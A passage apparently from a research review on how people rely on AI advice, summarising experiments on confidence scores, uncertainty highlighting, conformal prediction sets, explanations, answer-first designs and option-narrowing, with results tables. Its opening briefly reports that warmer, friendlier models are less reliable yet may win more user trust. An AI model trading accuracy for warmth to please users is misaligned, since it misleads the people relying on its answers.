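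Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models but did not measure whether people trusted them. If people respond to warm models as they did to the friendlier versions in the other experiments, they would trust the warm models more even though those models are less reliable. A developer who let users' preferences decide between a warm model and a blunt one could easily choose the one that is wrong more often.

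## Whether confidence displays, explanations and added effort improve reliance

People can learn how reliable an AI system is by checking which of its answers were right, but most users rarely find out. Designers therefore try to help users judge each answer as it arrives by displaying the system's confidence, listing several possible answers, explaining the reasoning, or making users think before they see the advice. Any of these can change how much people rely on a system, but to improve decisions, a design usually has to widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

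### Learning what a confidence score is worth

Many AI systems are overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Each participant judged 50 such claims, learning the answer after each one. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

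The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence behaved differently:

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Higher when right, centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI became less overreliant on it without becoming underreliant. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers, down from 62% at first, and 92% of its right ones.

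Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula:

*log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))*

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *b* is her general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she responds to its confidence. People began with *b* at about 0.6, so when the AI was 50% confident, they thought it had a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, and they put that chance at 13%.

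Reversed confidence scores were much harder to use. In the group shown them, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. On average, the low scorers in the reversed group ended up ignoring the score instead of inverting it.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct a biased confidence score themselves, developers may be able to accept worse calibration in exchange for other qualities. Their results support this only where users get quick feedback and the score separates right answers from wrong ones very well. In their experiment, an ideal observer could have correctly classified 97% of the AI's answers as right or wrong from the score alone. If a model states 98% confidence whether it is right or wrong, users can't learn through practice which answers to reject.

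### Confidence in an answer, a step or a word

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and the model's uncertainty may vary between them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty figure for each argument, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options.

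| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One figure | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words made people about six percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw a single figure followed fewer right answers and more wrong ones than people who saw no display, although chance could explain that difference.

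With the diagram, people clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also felt less sure of their own answers. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had summarised "all key information". Accuracy didn't detectably fall, which suggests that the skipped checks would not have caught many mistakes. Another participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

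These results may be mainly due to the poor quality of the confidence estimates, which dividing them into smaller parts doesn't fix. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good estimates because they wanted to reflect how current models behave, and these models often remain confident when they are wrong.

Expressing doubt in words can also affect reliance. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The same paper also cites evidence that disclaimers about a language model's limitations can reduce excessive trust.

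Hedging can lower people's accuracy even when it leads them to reject more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones, and each hedge makes people 30 percentage points less likely to accept the answer. On average, they will reject 3.6 more wrong answers but also 4.8 more right ones, so their accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points. This happens because 57% of the hedged answers are right, even though the model hedges three times as often when it is wrong. In this example, hedging helps only if most hedged answers are wrong, or if it leads people to check the answer instead of rejecting it.

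### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists more possible answers when the model is less sure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared such sets with lists that always contained three answers. They recruited 450 people to name objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identify emotions in online comments, or classify names in sentences. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

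People with prediction sets were more accurate than those with fixed lists on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with no help. On the emotion task, they got 59% right, compared with 55% for people with fixed lists. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, because a list of three can't show that the model is nearly certain. People also seem to have accepted the guarantee as stated. When the emotion sets were guaranteed to contain the right answer 92% of the time, people chose from them 92% of the time.

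On two of the tasks, however, people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone. The model's first guess was right on 67% of the emotion questions, eight points better than people with prediction sets. They couldn't copy that guess when a set had several answers, because the set didn't show which one the model ranked first. In the photograph task, unaided people already beat the model, and prediction sets improved their performance further.

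*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. Suppose a doctor sees a set containing two diagnoses, harmless mole and melanoma. She can't tell from the set alone which is more likely. If she also knew that the probabilities were 60% for a harmless mole and 25% for melanoma, she could weigh the danger of missing a cancer against the downsides of a biopsy.

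In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task, choosing among 1,000 possible labels for each image. Most of the images were distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow. People labelled 41% of images correctly with no predictions, 63% with the model's top guess, 64% with its top ten guesses and 66% with a prediction set. The top-guess and top-ten displays also showed the model's confidence in each guess.

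These averages combine very different results. On easy distorted images, people got about 90% right with the top guess and only 80% with a prediction set, though both displays always contained the right label. The next table covers hard distorted images, grouped by the length of their prediction sets.

| Display | Contained the right label (sets of about 30) | People were right | Contained the right label (sets of about 91) | People were right |
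|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top guess | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten guesses | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

On the images with the longest prediction sets, showing people the top ten guesses cut their accuracy from 52% to 30%. Those guesses usually left out the right label, and many people probably chose one of them anyway instead of looking for a better one. Prediction sets avoided this harm, but people who read through about 91 labels did no better than people who saw none.

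Distortion also violated the assumption behind the sets' guarantee. The sets still contained the right label 90% of the time because they grew so long. If a distortion had made the model confidently wrong, the sets could have been short and misleading.

Participants misjudged what the displays were worth. They said they would pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to use theirs again, about twice what it had added to their earnings. They offered slightly less for prediction sets than for the top ten guesses, although prediction sets had earned them slightly more.

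A designer can also forbid people to choose an answer outside the set. In an experiment in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people did better under this rule than when they could pick "Other" and choose freely. If sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, someone who goes outside them at random will be wrong at least 90% of the time. The rule helps people who can't tell when the right answer is missing from the set, but it stops a doctor who can tell from correcting the mistake.

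Prediction sets may also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that the usual remedy, making the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group, widened the gap in benefits between groups.

The skin program shows how this can happen. Its sets contained the true diagnosis for 95% of light-skinned patients but only 70% of dark-skinned ones. To bring both figures to 90%, the clinic has to lengthen the sets for dark-skinned patients and can shorten them for light-skinned patients. Doctors may then find the right diagnosis more easily for light-skinned patients, whom the program already served better. The researchers recommend giving both groups sets of equal average length instead. That may make doctors' accuracy more equal, but it could leave out the true diagnosis more often for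 dark-skinned patients, which a clinic would find hard to defend.

### Explanations and disclosed limitations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three sets of questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

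Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the human-AI team. In that situation, even an uninformative explanation can raise people's scores by making them agree with the AI more often.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations did reduce overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. An argument about a law exam question is much harder to check than a highlighted route, which probably explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results.

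Developers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment in which 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by a skin cancer program. One group was first shown that slightly rotating or blurring a picture of a lesion could greatly change the program's output. This group's trust in individual predictions differed from that of a group shown no examples, but not significantly from that of groups shown ordinary examples. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the true diagnoses.

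The paper concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The researchers divided the cases into five packages and measured the gap between each person's trust and the program's performance. Differences between packages explained about 31% of the variation in that gap, and the introduction explained only 3%. But the program performed better on some packages than on others, so the gap would have varied between packages even if everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 throughout. The packages explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people's trust seems to have responded only weakly to the program's performance.

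The participants rated predictions but made no decisions of their own, so the experiment can't show whether a warning stops people from following bad advice.

### Making people think first

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing designs, such as making people answer before they see the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A firm that chose its interface by customer preference could easily discard the one that best protects against overreliance.

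Answering a question before seeing a language model's advice doesn't protect people for long if the model is persuasive. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered alone first, but without feedback, most people who were unsure still switched to the answer of a model that had always been wrong. Answering first didn't give them a way to find out who was right. The experiments had no group that saw the advice straight away, so answering first may still have helped a little.

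Extra effort helps only when people can find the mistake by looking. In the experiment on medical questions, people who saw no uncertainty display clicked on links for more than half the questions and still got a third of their answers wrong. Likewise, Hurley and colleagues' participants took much longer when they drew routes before judging a specification, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

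### Beating the better of the two

Reducing overreliance does little good if people would do better by leaving the decision to the AI, or by ignoring it. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do harm when the AI was better.

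The harm can arise when a person overrides a more accurate AI without recognising which of its answers are wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 two-choice cases and the person on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 cases, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If she overrides it in half of their disagreements at random, she corrects 3.5 of its mistakes and introduces 13.5 of her own. Together they get 80 cases right, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would alone. To beat the AI, she has to recognise enough of the seven disagreements in which she is right. A person who knows the task better than the AI probably finds such cases easier to recognise, which would explain why the pattern depends on who is better.

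A display can help her only if it marks some of those seven cases, and a model's confidence may not. Cresswell and colleagues found that unaided people also did worse on questions where the model gave long sets. When the same cases are hard for both the model and the person, low confidence flags answers she can't improve.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that limits people's options so that they don't have to judge when the AI is right. The 1,600 participants played a game in which they fought a wildfire by repeatedly choosing a burning square on a map. The AI scored every burning square, and the system let people choose only from those with scores close to the best. People using the system scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and more than 2% higher than the AI, although the AI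 was much better than unaided people.

A number *ε* controls how much choice people have. The system rescales the scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, adds a small random boost to every option except the best, then offers those within *ε* of the best. Ignoring the boost, if three squares score 1, 0.95 and 0.6, an *ε* of 0.1 leaves the first two. An *ε* of 0 leaves only the AI's choice, and an *ε* of 1 allows everything. Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in *ε* can change the average result only by a limited amount, so they can search for a good value by trying a few, then testing more near the ones that work best.

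People's trust in the AI matters much less with this design, because they can't reject all of its suggestions. If the AI gets worse, they have to choose from worse options until somebody adjusts *ε*. Finding the right value also takes many rounds of the same task, each with a clear score, which the designers of a robo-adviser could not get quickly.
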